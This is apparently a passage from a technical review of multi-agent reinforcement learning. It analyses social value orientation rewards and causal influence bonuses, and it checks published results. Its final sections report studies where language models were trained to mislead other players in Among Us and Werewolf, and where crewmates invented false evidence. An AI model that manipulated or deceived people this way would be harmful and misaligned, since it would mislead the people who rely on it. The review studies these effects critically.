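A player who values the joint payoff no longer faces a dilemma, but one who values only a small gap between the players' payoffs has no reason to prefer mutual cooperation, since two defectors receive equal payoffs just as two cooperators do.

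The theory is easy to abuse, because a psychologist can explain any choice by picking the transformation after seeing what people did. Griffin, in *Social Exchange Theory of John Thibaut & Harold Kelley*, asks whether the transformations are testable refinements or attempts to rescue a faulty hypothesis. One remedy is to measure people's orientations separately, before they play.

### The ring of orientations

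Social value orientation can be shown on a graph with a person's own outcome on the horizontal axis and another person's outcome on the vertical axis. The orientation is the angle of the direction in which the person would most like to move. It is 0° for an individualist (along the horizontal axis), 45° for a prosocial person, 90° for an altruist (straight up), and −45° for a competitor, who wants more for themselves and less for the other person.

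These directions lie on a ring. *Role Play* (Long, Wen and colleagues, 2024) marks eight types on it, 45° apart. The remaining four are rarer and stranger, such as the "martyr" at 135°, who values the other's gain and their own loss. (The paper's formula for the angle has its ratio upside down, which doesn't fit the paper's labels.) Work on learning agents mostly uses angles between 0° and 90°.

To find a person's angle, psychologists use versions of the dictator game, in which guesses about a stranger's behaviour can't affect the answer. The Slider Measure, which Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011) introduced in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, has six main questions of this kind. In one of them, a person keeps any amount from 50 to 100 and the stranger gets the rest of 150. The score is

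SVO = arctan((mean given to other − 50) / (mean kept for self − 50)).

Someone who keeps an average of 85 and gives an average of 70 scores arctan(20/35), or about 30°, which is within the prosocial range of 22.45° to 57.15°. Individualists score between −12.04° and 22.45°, competitors score below that, and altruists score above the prosocial range. The questions cover only part of the ring, so a person who gave away as much as possible every time would score 61.39°. People's scores are therefore not on the same scale as the angles that designers give to agents.

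Murphy and colleagues tried their measure and two older ones on 56 people. On average, about 59% came out as prosocial and 35% as individualist, with very few competitors. Of those who took the Slider Measure twice, 89% stayed in the same category. But in a separate study, where 100 people took the test and then played a Prisoner's Dilemma once, the correlation between angle and cooperation was only 0.239, so the angle accounted for about 6% of the variation in choices. One possible reason is that some prosocial people cooperate only if they expect the other player to do so.

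The angle also can't reliably distinguish two kinds of prosocial people. Someone who always chooses equal shares scores 37.48°, which is within the range of 37.09° to 52.91° possible for someone who maximises the joint total. Murphy and colleagues added nine optional questions to tell them apart. Researchers who gave SVO to learning agents used two formulas that differ in much the same way.

### The weighted form

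The simpler formula adds up two incomes:

uᵢ = rᵢ·cos θ + r̄₋ᵢ·sin θ

Here rᵢ is agent i's own reward, r̄₋ᵢ is the average reward of all the other agents, and θ is the agent's angle. At 0° only the agent's own reward counts, at 45° both count equally, and at 90° only the others' average counts.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent facing a cooperator gets 3·cos θ + 3·sin θ by cooperating and 5·cos θ by defecting. Cooperation is better when tan θ is above 2/3, so when θ is above 33.7°. Against a defector, cooperating gives 5·sin θ and defecting gives cos θ + sin θ, so cooperation is better above 14.0°. An agent with an angle above 33.7° should always cooperate, and one below 14.0° should always defect. Between the two angles, the best reply is the opposite of the other player's action, as in Chicken.

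In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) tested this form on a grid game with the same payoffs. Two agents collect green (cooperative) and red (selfish) resources, and when one hits the other with a beam, their inventories determine what each earns. Among agents trained at −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, those with higher angles carried more green relative to red. Each agent learned either to cooperate or to defect regardless of whom it met, which fits the calculation that one choice is always better at each of these angles.

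Calling 45° "prosocial" is a little misleading in groups of more than two, because the angle weighs an agent's own reward against the average of the others' rewards. For two agents, 45° amounts to maximising their total reward. In a group of five, an agent at 45° gives each of the other four agents' rewards only a quarter of the weight it gives its own. Equal weight for all five members requires tan θ = 4, an angle of 76°. For seven members, the angle is 80.5°.

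The required angle depends on the game. In the five-player pot game, an agent that contributes loses 0.4 points and gives each of the others 0.6, so the threshold is again 33.7°. Games played over many steps may require a larger angle. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, let each agent keep a fraction s of its reward and split the rest equally among the others. Apart from a scaling factor, this is the weighted form with tan θ = (1 − s)/s. They first trained agents on their own rewards, then lowered s in stages to see when the agents would abandon the selfish behavior they had learned.

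In one of their seven-player games, the group collected 208 points on average when agents kept 46% of their rewards, 295 when they kept 33%, and 540 when they kept 29%. Sharing more did not raise the score further. The largest increase came between 33% and 29%, which correspond to angles of about 64° and 68°. The agents had to give others much more weight than at 45°, though they could still favour themselves over any single other agent.

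### The target form

McKee and colleagues instead set a target for how reward is divided and penalise an agent for missing it. The observed division is also an angle:

θ(R) = arctan(r̄₋ᵢ / rᵢ)

It is 0° if the agent has earned everything, 45° if it has earned as much as the average of the others, and 90° if it has earned nothing while others have earned something. The agent learns from

uᵢ = rᵢ − w·|θ_SVO − θ(R)|

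where θ_SVO is the target and w sets the size of the penalty.

With a target of 45° in the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both meet the target exactly, so they are still worth 3 and 1. If one player exploits the other, both miss the target by 45° (0.785 radians). The exploiter gets 5 − 0.785w, which is below 3 when w is above about 2.55 per radian, so cooperation becomes the best reply to a cooperator. Defection remains the best reply to a defector however large w is, because it gives 1 while cooperating gives −0.785w. The result is a Stag Hunt, as it was with guilt and envy. Equal low rewards meet the target as well as equal high rewards do, and only the agent's own extrinsic reward favours the higher ones.

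A higher target can remove this trap. With a target of 75°, an agent that defects against a defector observes 45° and misses by 30°, while one that cooperates observes 90° and misses by only 15°. If w is above about 3.8, this 15° improvement is worth more than the point lost by cooperating, so cooperation becomes the better choice against either kind of partner. This can work only for targets above 67.5°, the midpoint between 45° and 90°. At 60°, mutual defection is closer to the target than being exploited is, so no value of w makes it better to cooperate with a defector.

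The two formulas differ in other ways too:

- An agent with a weighted reward and an angle between 0° and 90° always gains when others earn more. With the target form, it can be penalised for others earning too much. At a target of 0°, supposedly plain selfishness, the agent loses reward whenever the others earn anything.
- The weighted form can use rewards as they arrive, because it only adds them up. The target form needs a ratio, which is nearly useless on a single step when most agents have earned nothing. McKee and colleagues therefore use smoothed rewards, as Hughes and colleagues did for inequity aversion.
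- The observed angle depends on shares and not on amounts. An agent that has one apple while the others have none misses its target by as much as if it had a hundred.

The last property makes the penalty persist. With a target of 90° and w = 0.2, the only agent to have eaten an apple loses 0.31 points per step. All smoothed rewards fade at the same rate, so their ratio and the penalty stay the same until another agent eats. After four steps, the total penalty exceeds the reward for the apple. Under inequity aversion, by contrast, the penalty for a single apple fades.

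### Uniform and mixed populations

McKee and colleagues mainly asked whether agents do better when their angles differ. They trained populations of 30 agents, each with its own network, on HarvestPatch and Cleanup. They drew five agents at random for each 1,000-step episode, so each agent's partners kept changing.

For each game they trained 12 uniform populations, four with every agent at 0°, four at 45° and four at 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, 16 for each of five mean angles (15°, 30°, 45°, 60° and 75°), drawing the agents' angles from bell curves with standard deviations between 5.6° and 11.3°. Angles varied fairly little within each mixed population. With a mean of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°, for example, about two-thirds of the agents would be between 67.5° and 82.5°, and hardly any would be close to selfish.

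The results at the end of training were as follows (means, with standard deviations of the returns in brackets):

| Population | HarvestPatch: collective return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: collective return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform 0° | 587.6 (101.7) | 0.90 | −9.9 (11.7) | 0.16 |
| Uniform 45° | 665.9 (52.4) | 0.97 | 1.1 (2.1) | 0.54 |
| Uniform 90° | 1552.7 (248.2) | 0.29 | 563.8 (235.2) | 0.41 |
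| Mixed, mean 15° | 553.4 (574.6) | 0.90 | −0.1 (5.7) | 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 658.7 (107.1) | 0.94 | 2.0 (2.4) | 0.40 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764.1 (236.3) | 0.95 | 6.3 (7.1) | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 860.9 (121.5) | 0.91 | 318.5 (335.0) | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1167.9 (232.6) | 0.76 | 1938.5 (560.6) | 0.87 |

In Cleanup, the mixed populations averaging 75° collected more than three times as much reward as the uniform altruists and shared it far more equally. In HarvestPatch, the uniform altruists collected the most but shared it very unequally.

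Agents at or near 45° earned almost nothing in Cleanup. This agrees with the Prisoner's Dilemma calculation, in which a target of equal shares gives an agent no reason to cooperate first. This result isn't a fair test of 45° in general, though, because McKee and colleagues tuned the penalty weights (0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup) on populations of 20 altruists, and a target of 45° may need a different weight.

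They also compared median returns, because the total can be high even when most agents earn little. In HarvestPatch, the median was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it was 14.4 in mixed populations and 4.2 in uniform ones. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001 and p = 0.020).

These medians are far smaller than the collective returns, and the two sets of figures are consistent only if collective return is the sum over all 30 agents in a population. If so, agents in the mixed 75° populations earned an average of about 65 points each in Cleanup, and the uniform altruists about 19. In HarvestPatch the averages were about 39 and 52. But the typical uniform altruist in HarvestPatch earned much less than 52, with an estimated median of roughly 6. This estimate comes from the uniform median of 15.8, which pools all three angles. The populations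 at 0° and 45° shared so evenly that their medians must have been near their averages of 20 and 22, so the altruists' median must have been much lower to bring the pooled figure down to 15.8.

### Why altruists split into givers and takers

The equality score of 0.29 in HarvestPatch is what a population would have if 29% of its members, or about nine agents out of 30, shared everything equally and the rest got nothing. The 0.41 in Cleanup would correspond to about twelve agents. McKee and colleagues found that most agents in these populations did the group's work while a minority specialised in collecting the apples.

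The reason is that a whole group can't meet a target of 90°. Some agent has to eat the apples, and eating them moves it away from the target. If five altruists share equally, each observes 45° and misses the target by 45°, so their misses total 225°. If one agent eats everything, it misses by 90° and the other four meet the target, so the total falls to 90°. With the Cleanup weight of 0.1, the agent that eats loses 0.157 points per step, which it more than recovers if it gets an apple at least every six steps.

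So an agent can do well by avoiding the penalty or by eating enough to outweigh it, and five identical agents can end up in different roles. McKee and colleagues point out that Kelley and Thibaut described a similar problem in people. In some situations, if one person acts for a second person's benefit, the second person does better by following their own given payoffs than by being equally selfless.

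Agents can also specialise under rewards other than the target form. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in Cleanup on a reward that combines a weight on the other agent's return with a preference for equality. As they lowered the weight on an agent's own return from 0.9 to 0.1, the pair cleaned more and shared the cleaning more evenly. When that weight became extremely small, the agents divided both the work and the apples very unequally.

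In the same study, pairs that learned from their average reward ended up with one cleaner and one eater in all ten runs. That reward is the weighted form at 45°, which does nothing to discourage an unequal split. In a harder version of the game, where the cleaning beam failed half the time, these pairs collected 42% less than pairs with the preference for equality. Strengthening that preference made rewards and work more equal without changing the total amount of cleaning. This suggests that a preference for equality could also remedy the split, without requiring agents with different angles.

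### How high-angle agents behave

To see how the angles affected the agents' behavior, McKee and colleagues took one successful mixed population for each game and recorded 100 episodes. Both populations had a mean angle of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°.

In HarvestPatch, agents with higher angles were less likely to eat the last apple in a patch. The researchers scored this abstention from 0 to 1, counting early destruction of a patch more heavily than late destruction. An extra 10° of angle raised the score by about 0.065. These agents also kept further from the others. Several agents in one patch can finish it quickly, so spreading out protects the apples even if no agent tracks how many are left.

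In Cleanup, agents with higher angles removed more pollution, about 17 units more per episode for each extra 10°. They also left for the river earlier, while they could still see apples in the orchard. Leaving early keeps the apples growing, whereas a selfish agent has little reason to leave until they run out.

In both games, agents with higher targets observed higher angles, so they left a larger share for others. Most still kept somewhat more than their targets called for, which is to be expected because the formula rewards them for every apple. These relationships come from one population per game, and McKee and colleagues selected both from those that had done well, so they show how successful groups work, not how often groups succeed.

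### The angle or the mixture?

McKee and colleagues attribute the better results to diversity. If some agents have lower targets than others, the group doesn't have to invent an eater among identical altruists, and an agent that meets many kinds of partners may learn a more flexible policy. (They tested agents only with members of their own population, so how SVO agents fare with unfamiliar partners is a separate matter.)

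The experiment doesn't separate the effect of mixing from the effect of the angle, because it included no uniform population at 75°. Agents at 75° would have much less reason to specialise than agents at 90° do. If five of them share equally, they miss their targets by a total of 150°. If one eats everything, the total is 135°, so specialising reduces the total only slightly. The improvement in equality might also have appeared with 30 identical agents at 75°.

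Mixed and uniform populations have the same average orientation only at 45°. There, mixing made little difference (764.1 against 665.9 in HarvestPatch and 6.3 against 1.1 in Cleanup), and the spreads overlapped in both games. The comparison of median returns has the same mismatch, because the mixed populations average 15° to 75° while the uniform ones are at 0°, 45° and 90°. In Cleanup, most of the mixed median of 14.4 must come from the populations around 75°, because those with means of 45° or less earned almost nothing.

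Comparing populations with the same mean angle but different spreads is a better test of mixing. In HarvestPatch, median returns rose slightly with the spread in populations with high mean angles (p = 0.030 for the interaction). McKee and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup (p = 0.30), where the mixed populations had looked most impressive. The evidence that high angles help is therefore much stronger than the evidence that variety helps.

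Giving agents different angles makes their behaviour more varied. Madhushani and colleagues trained five agents with angles from −15° to 90° in a game where some mushrooms feed the agent that eats them, some feed everyone, and some feed only the others. Agents with low angles ate the first kind and sometimes a fourth kind that destroys other mushrooms, while those with high angles ate more of the kinds that feed others. Agents without SVO behaved much alike. The study measured how varied the behaviour was, but not whether the variety increased the group's reward.

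A designer using SVO must choose the angles. Uniform altruists achieved the highest total in HarvestPatch, while a mixture around 75° did so in Cleanup, so no single setting was best for both. Guo and colleagues used 90° for the SVO agents in their benchmark. *Fairness over Equality* tests SVO where agents receive different rewards for the same work, which complicates the choice. McKee and colleagues suggest an evolutionary search, in which populations with different distributions of angles compete and the most successful distributions survive. Their experiments required 92 populations per game to compare eight settings.

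## Causal influence: a bonus for changing what others do

The influence reward depends on what other agents do, whereas inequity aversion and social value orientation adjust an agent's reward according to what others earn. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019) proposed giving an agent a bonus whenever its action changes another agent's choice of action. They expected this to help groups coordinate, since agents can't coordinate without responding to one another, but it is less obvious why it should make them cooperate.

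### How an agent measures its influence

The bonus relies on a counterfactual, which compares what happened with what would have happened if one thing had been different. Suppose agent B sees what agent A does before choosing its own action. B's network takes A's action as one of its inputs and gives a probability for each action open to B. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Take the probabilities that B's network gives after A's actual action.
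2. Replace A's action with each alternative in turn, keep everything else that B sees and remembers the same, and run the network again.
3. Average the probabilities over all of A's possible actions, weighting each by how likely A was to take it. This gives B's behaviour as it would be if B ignored A.
4. Measure how far the probabilities in step 1 are from the average in step 3.

The usual measure for step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions p and q over the same set of actions x, it is

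D(p ‖ q) = Σₓ p(x)·ln(p(x)/q(x)).

It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If aᵢ is agent i's action and sⱼ is what agent j observes, agent i's influence is

cᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ D( p(aⱼ | aᵢ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) )

where p(aⱼ | sⱼ) is the average from step 3. The agent learns from

uᵢ = v·rᵢ + w·cᵢ

where rᵢ is its extrinsic reward, and v and w are weights that the designer chooses.

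Suppose B moves with probability 0.9 if A moves and 0.1 if A stays, and A does each half the time. B's average probability of moving is then 0.5. When A moves, its influence is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. A earns the same for staying, because that shifts B's probability of moving equally far the other way.

If A moves 90% of the time, B's average rises to 0.82. A's moving now makes little difference to what B would do on average, but A's staying makes a large one:

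| How often A moves | B's average chance of moving | Influence when A moves | Influence when A stays | A's average influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.03 | 1.24 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0 | (never happens) | 0 |

B responds to A the same way in every row, so the bonuses differ only because of how often A takes each action. The bonus is larger for the action A takes less often, which pushes A toward taking each action half the time. An agent whose actions are completely predictable gets no bonus, however closely others watch it.

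### Mutual information and empowerment

A's average influence is equal to the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much knowing one action tells an observer about the other. To see why, weight each of A's influence scores by how often A takes that action and add them up:

I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ) = Σ p(aᵢ)·D( p(aⱼ | aᵢ) ‖ p(aⱼ) )

The sum runs over agent i's actions, with everything the agents observe and remember held fixed. It is the standard definition of mutual information. With two actions, the maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. A reaches this maximum by taking each action half the time while B always copies A or always does the opposite.

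Jaques and colleagues give the bonus for each action separately, so that an agent can learn which of its actions had an effect. They also tried other measures in place of KL divergence, and two of these gave the best results in the first experiment. The best setting in Harvest used pointwise mutual information, which depends on the action B actually takes. If A moves half the time, its bonus for moving is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 when B follows and −1.61 when B stays, which still averages 0.37. The best setting in Cleanup used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the midpoint between them and doesn't average to the mutual information of the two actions. The derivation therefore motivates the method more than it describes every agent they trained, although they report that the choice of measure made little difference.

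Work on single agents uses a related bonus called empowerment, which is the mutual information between an agent's actions and the future state of its surroundings. It is high when the agent has a lot of control over what happens next. The influence reward is roughly empowerment with another agent's choices in place of the future state.

### Influence without regard to welfare

The formula for influence does not include any agent's reward. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) also notes that the bonus is the same whether or not the influence benefits the agent or those it affects.

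In the example above, "moving" could mean following A to an apple tree or, equally, running away. Suppose A fires the fining beam in Cleanup or Harvest on one step in ten, and B flees with probability 0.9 when A fires and 0.1 when it doesn't. A then earns 1.24 nats of influence for each shot and 0.03 for each step without one. When a shot hits, A loses 1 point and B loses 50. With v = 1, A still gains overall from a hit if the influence weight is above about 0.82.

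The influence bonus has no consistent effect on cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma either. If the players choose at the same moment, neither can respond to the other, so the bonus is zero and defection remains the better choice. Suppose instead that A chooses first, and B cooperates with probability 0.9 if A cooperated and 0.1 if A defected. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, A averages 2.7 points for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, so even a selfish A should cooperate. But if A cooperates nine times out of ten, the bonus is 1.24 for defecting and only 0.03 for cooperating. A weight above about 1.07 on the bonus then gives defection the higher total reward, so A learns to defect more often, whereas selfish learning would have produced cooperation.

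Jaques and colleagues mention a hostile use of a similar quantity. In 2018, Guckelsberger and colleagues built a video-game adversary that maximised its influence over the player's next state while minimising the player's empowerment. In practice, it mostly stayed close to the player.

The case that rewarding influence leads to cooperation therefore depends on what agents learn in particular games. Jaques and colleagues ran three experiments, each with five agents in Cleanup and Harvest, using the same A3C algorithm as the original work on inequity aversion.

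### Movements that became signals

In the first experiment, only some agents were influencers. They acted first on each step, and the others saw their actions before choosing. This order prevents a circular dependency, in which A's choice depends on B's and B's depends on A's, and it means that influence runs in only one direction. The researchers computed the bonus directly from the other agents' networks, so training was centralised.

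The researchers compared agents that received the influence bonus with ordinary selfish agents and with agents that could see one another's actions but got no bonus. Seeing the actions helped somewhat, but the bonus eventually raised the collective return well above that of both comparison groups. In Cleanup, the influence groups finished with a collective return of 190, compared with 89 for the selfish groups. In Harvest, the returns were 1,073 and 485, after the researchers dropped runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples. Each result comes from five runs with the best settings found in a search. The best Cleanup groups had one influencer, and the best Harvest groups had three.

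Jaques and colleagues watched some of the most successful groups to see what the influencers were doing. In one Cleanup group, the lone influencer stood still except when it was going after an apple, while the other agents wandered around waiting for apples to grow. A nearby agent that saw the influencer set off could therefore infer that there was an apple just outside its own view. An agent at the river could infer that no apples had grown yet if the influencer turned away from the orchard. The researchers compare this to the waggle dance of honeybees, and they saw a similar effect in Harvest.

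The bonus explains why standing still was useful to the influencer. Because it moved only to get apples, its movements were a sign that apples were present, which gave other agents a reason to respond. If it had moved all the time, they could have learned nothing from its movements.

These observations come from a few successful groups, so they show what influence can lead to but not how often. They also show influence easing a shortage of information, which is only part of the problem in Cleanup. A cleaner that knows the orchard is empty avoids a wasted walk and may go on cleaning. But better signals can raise a group's total reward without making any agent more willing to do work that earns it no reward.

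### A channel for messages

The second experiment gave agents an explicit way to communicate. On each step, every agent sent one symbol from a small set (nine in the best Cleanup setting and seven in Harvest), and all the others received it on the next step. The symbols had no meaning at the start. Selfish agents usually fail to use such a channel, which economists call cheap talk because sending a message doesn't reduce the sender's payoff or commit it to anything.

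Each agent had two policies, one for acting and one for speaking. The acting policy learned only from extrinsic reward. The speaking policy also received the influence bonus, measured by how much a message changed the other agents' next actions. In a comparison group, the speaking policy learned from extrinsic reward alone.

Agents with the bonus learned faster and had a higher collective return for most of training in both games. In Cleanup, the best setting gave the speaking policy no extrinsic reward (v = 0), so it learned only from whether the other agents reacted. In Harvest, the best setting kept the extrinsic reward and gave influence a weight of 4.8.

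Agents with the bonus sent more consistent messages than the comparison group, tending to use the same symbol whenever they took the same action. Their messages were related to what listeners did next, but only at moments of high influence, while in the comparison group there was almost no relation at all. An agent's influence was above its own average on fewer than 10% of steps, so listeners apparently ignored most messages and acted on a few.

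Jaques and colleagues also tested whether being influenced benefited the listener. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were influenced more by others tended to earn more extrinsic reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This fits the idea that the messages carried useful information, but the correlation could also have another cause. Some settings make all learning work better, so an agent trained with them would probably be better at both reading messages and collecting apples. Blocking or scrambling the messages in trained groups would have been a more direct test.

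### A learned model of other agents

The first two experiments needed access to the other agents' networks. In the third, each agent learned its own model of other agents (MOA). This extra part of its network predicts everyone's next action from their last actions and the agent's own view of the map. It learns by comparing its predictions with what the others do.

An agent can then estimate its influence privately. It feeds the model its actual action and the alternatives, then calculates its bonus by comparing the predictions. The bonus now measures influence on the others' next actions, so all five agents can influence one another without circularity.

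If a model is trained only on observation, its predictions might reflect coincidence rather than influence. If A and B both walk toward the same new apple, A's step seems to predict B's although it didn't cause it. Jaques and colleagues avoid this by holding A's view of the map fixed when they compare A's possible actions. The apple is then the same in every comparison, so it can't account for differences between the predictions. But if the model is inaccurate, an agent will receive a bonus for influence it doesn't have. The researchers therefore gave the bonus only for influencing agents in view, whose actions the model predicted better. They note that this may also encourage agents to stay close together.

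The comparison group had the same model but no bonus. Learning to predict others helped these agents somewhat, but agents with the bonus consistently collected more. Their final scores were 392 in Cleanup, the highest of the three versions, and 588 in Harvest, the lowest. Each version beat the published score for inequity aversion in only one of the two games.

### The agent in the box

Jaques and colleagues also built a small environment to check that the bonus works as intended. One agent is locked in a box. The other can use a special action to open the box or eat apples, which never run out.

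Selfish agents ended up opening the box in none of the runs, while agents with the influence bonus opened it in 88%, usually within the first few steps. Their influence reward jumped when the box opened, because an agent that can leave its box has many more options and its behaviour changes a great deal.

The test confirms that the bonus can lead an agent to do something helpful that it would otherwise never do. But it involves no social dilemma, because opening the box takes only one action and apples are plentiful enough that the freed agent takes nothing from the one that let it out. The researchers also designed the environment so that the most influential action was a kind one. By the same formula, locking a free agent in a box would also produce a jump in influence. An agent that plans ahead has one reason to avoid this, since a locked-up agent has few choices left to influence. That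 would lead it to keep others able to respond, but not necessarily to keep them well off.

### When influence should help the listener

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence another in a non-cooperative way, and that whether influence leads to cooperation may depend on the game and on the weights. They argue that messages are safer than physical actions because nothing forces a listener to act on a message, and because the listener's acting policy learns only from extrinsic reward. A listener will therefore learn to respond only to messages that help it earn more, so a speaker can gain influence only by sending such messages.

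The argument also depends on the agents meeting repeatedly. A speaker that misleads its listeners gains influence only until they learn to ignore it. Jaques and colleagues concede that the argument may not hold in one-off encounters, where a liar has no future influence to lose. It also fails if listeners have stopped learning, or learn more slowly than the speaker finds new ways to mislead them.

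None of this protects agents from physical influence. An agent can ignore a symbol, but it loses 50 points if it ignores the fining beam. Given their high collective returns, the best groups probably spent little time fining each other, but the bonus doesn't guarantee this.

The group may not benefit even if every listener benefits from every message. In Harvest, a message that leads a listener to the last apple in an area earns the listener a point, and because the message is truthful, the speaker keeps its influence in later rounds. But the message also helps to destroy the orchard. The argument therefore shows at best that influence through messages benefits the agent that receives them.

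### Attempts to repeat the results

Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023) had less success with the influence bonus. In *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, they used PPO to train groups of five agents in both games, and rewarded every agent for influencing any other agent in view. In Cleanup, these agents did only slightly better than selfish ones. They did about as well as agents with a curiosity bonus, which rewards an agent for reaching situations that its own model predicts badly, whether or not they involve other agents. A population with mixed SVO angles did much better than either. In Harvest, most of the methods scored about the same as selfish learning.

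These agents trained for at most 1 million steps. In their first experiment, Jaques and colleagues introduced the bonus gradually over 20 to 350 million steps, so the agents here may have trained too briefly for influence to have much effect. But the mixed SVO agents reached their best score in Cleanup after only 222,000 steps, which suggests that influence, even if it works with longer training, is a much slower way to get cooperation.

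*Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Heemskerk, 2020) combined curiosity with empowerment and found no conclusive evidence that intrinsic rewards changed the results in either game. It used PPO without tuning the settings, and PPO failed altogether in Harvest. *Sequential Social Dilemma Games* is an open-source version of the two games that Jaques helped to develop. Its documentation, in a copy kept by timf34, also gives only untuned PPO results and lists A3C as untested. These results cast doubt on how easily the bonus works with other algorithms and smaller budgets, but neither source repeats the original training.

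A more informative failure comes from two tasks in which agents share all their rewards and so face no dilemma. In one, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (*Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2019) showed a speaker one handwritten digit and a listener another. The speaker sent one of 20 symbols, the listener guessed the sum of the two digits, and both earned 1 point if the guess was right. Without communication, the best possible average is 0.1. The researchers counted a run as good if it ended above 0.2. None of the 50 runs with an influence bonus for the speaker met this standard, and neither did any run without a bonus.

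Eccles and colleagues explain that the symbol that most affects a given listener is the same whatever digit the speaker sees, so the bonus does not reward the speaker for sending different symbols for different digits. In their runs, the speaker never gained any influence at all. This fits the argument that listeners respond only to useful messages. At the start no message is useful, so listeners ignore them all, and the influence bonus stays at zero until a listener begins to respond.

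Two other rewards did much better. One encouraged the speaker to send different symbols in different situations, and 98% of runs were good. The other encouraged the listener to react to whatever it heard, and 88% were good. In a longer game, where one agent can see a treasure and only the other can reach it, the speaker's influence bonus again brought no significant improvement.

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, found a related problem in simple matrix games, where agents can send messages that clearly reflect what they are about to do without any other agent reacting. They therefore recommend measuring whether messages change the listener's behaviour, with a formula very close to the influence reward. Influence works well as a test of whether agents are communicating, even where rewarding it fails to get them to start.

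### Giving influence a purpose

Many later methods keep the idea of influence but specify what it should achieve. *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (Fayad and Ibrahim, 2021) rewards an agent for helping its teammates get closer to their own targets, measured by the gap between the future reward that a teammate's network predicts and the value it is learning to predict. The method was tested on two fully cooperative tasks. In the first, two agents must push a heavy box to a wall by pushing in the same direction at the same time. The method scored 147 on average, against 87 for the original influence reward. In the second, two agents must open doors and meet in the right room, and the method succeeded 68% of the time, against 25% for the original. It also includes a bonus for trying new combinations of actions, so the new definition of influence may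 account for only part of the difference.

Work from 2025 mostly uses influence to help teams explore. Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues (2025), in *PIMAEX*, combine it with curiosity, rewarding agents for leading one another to unfamiliar situations. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concentrates the influence of several agents on the same important parts of the environment, so that their efforts add up. Its survey of the field lists methods that reward an agent for encouraging beneficial behaviour in others, discouraging undesirable behaviour or changing what others earn.

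In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, each agent maximises empowerment, or control over future states, and the designer chooses whose control counts, which makes the agent egoistic or altruistic. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examined a risk of choosing one beneficiary, using an assistant that maximises a user's empowerment while a bystander is present. This reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of 110 layouts. When the assistant's goal also included the bystander's empowerment, the bystander gained in 52% of those layouts, with no significant change in the others. In one layout described in the paper, the bystander's gain left the user significantly worse off.

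Language models have made it possible to reward influence in ordinary conversation. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used the game Among Us, in which a group of crewmates must work out which player, the impostor, is secretly killing them. After each message, the researchers asked every living crewmate whom it would vote for. The speaker's reward was the change in the total probability that these crewmates gave to the impostor. If four crewmates each raise that probability from 0.2 to 0.35, for example, the speaker's reward is 0.6.

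This reward penalizes speakers for moving others away from the truth. Combined with training that taught crewmates to identify the impostor from what they had seen and heard, it doubled the win rate compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the gain came from the listening training, and the speaking reward added relatively little. Sarkar and colleagues also found that crewmates sometimes invented evidence against the real impostor. False evidence can still earn the reward because it depends only on whether listeners reach a true conclusion.

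The researchers reversed the sign of the impostor's reward, so that it was rewarded for misleading the crew. The impostor learned to copy the crewmates' way of talking and to accuse others in return, which sometimes worked.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, tested harmful influence more directly. They trained five models to play a role in One Night Werewolf that knows who the werewolf is and wins by protecting it. Each model's reward depended on getting the other players to vote for an innocent player of its choice. All five improved, but the rate at which others voted for the chosen target rose by 28.7% for DeepSeek-7B and only 2.1% for Qwen3-4B. The werewolf's side also won far more often with DeepSeek-7B.

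The other players in these games were pretrained models and did not learn from being misled. They therefore lacked the protection that Jaques and colleagues describe, in which listeners gradually stop believing an unreliable speaker. Many deployed language models would be in a similar position if they met a persuasive agent only once.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models to sway votes on whether to approve a team in the game Avalon. The other players voted before reading the trained model's message and again afterwards, so measuring influence required no simulation. All five models improved, by 10.6% to 21.3%, which suggests that influence is easier to learn when the reward compares behaviour with and without the message.

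Influence can also do harm when the influencer means well but is mistaken. In a separate test without training, Zhang and colleagues prompted models on the innocent side of Werewolf to plan how to sway the others. For Qwen3-4B, this lowered the win rate from 21% to 12%. When the model was also prompted to work out who the werewolves were, the win rate rose to 34%. The researchers suggest that persuasion without a sound view of the facts can lead a group to suspect the wrong player.

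## Reciprocity by returning benefit and harm

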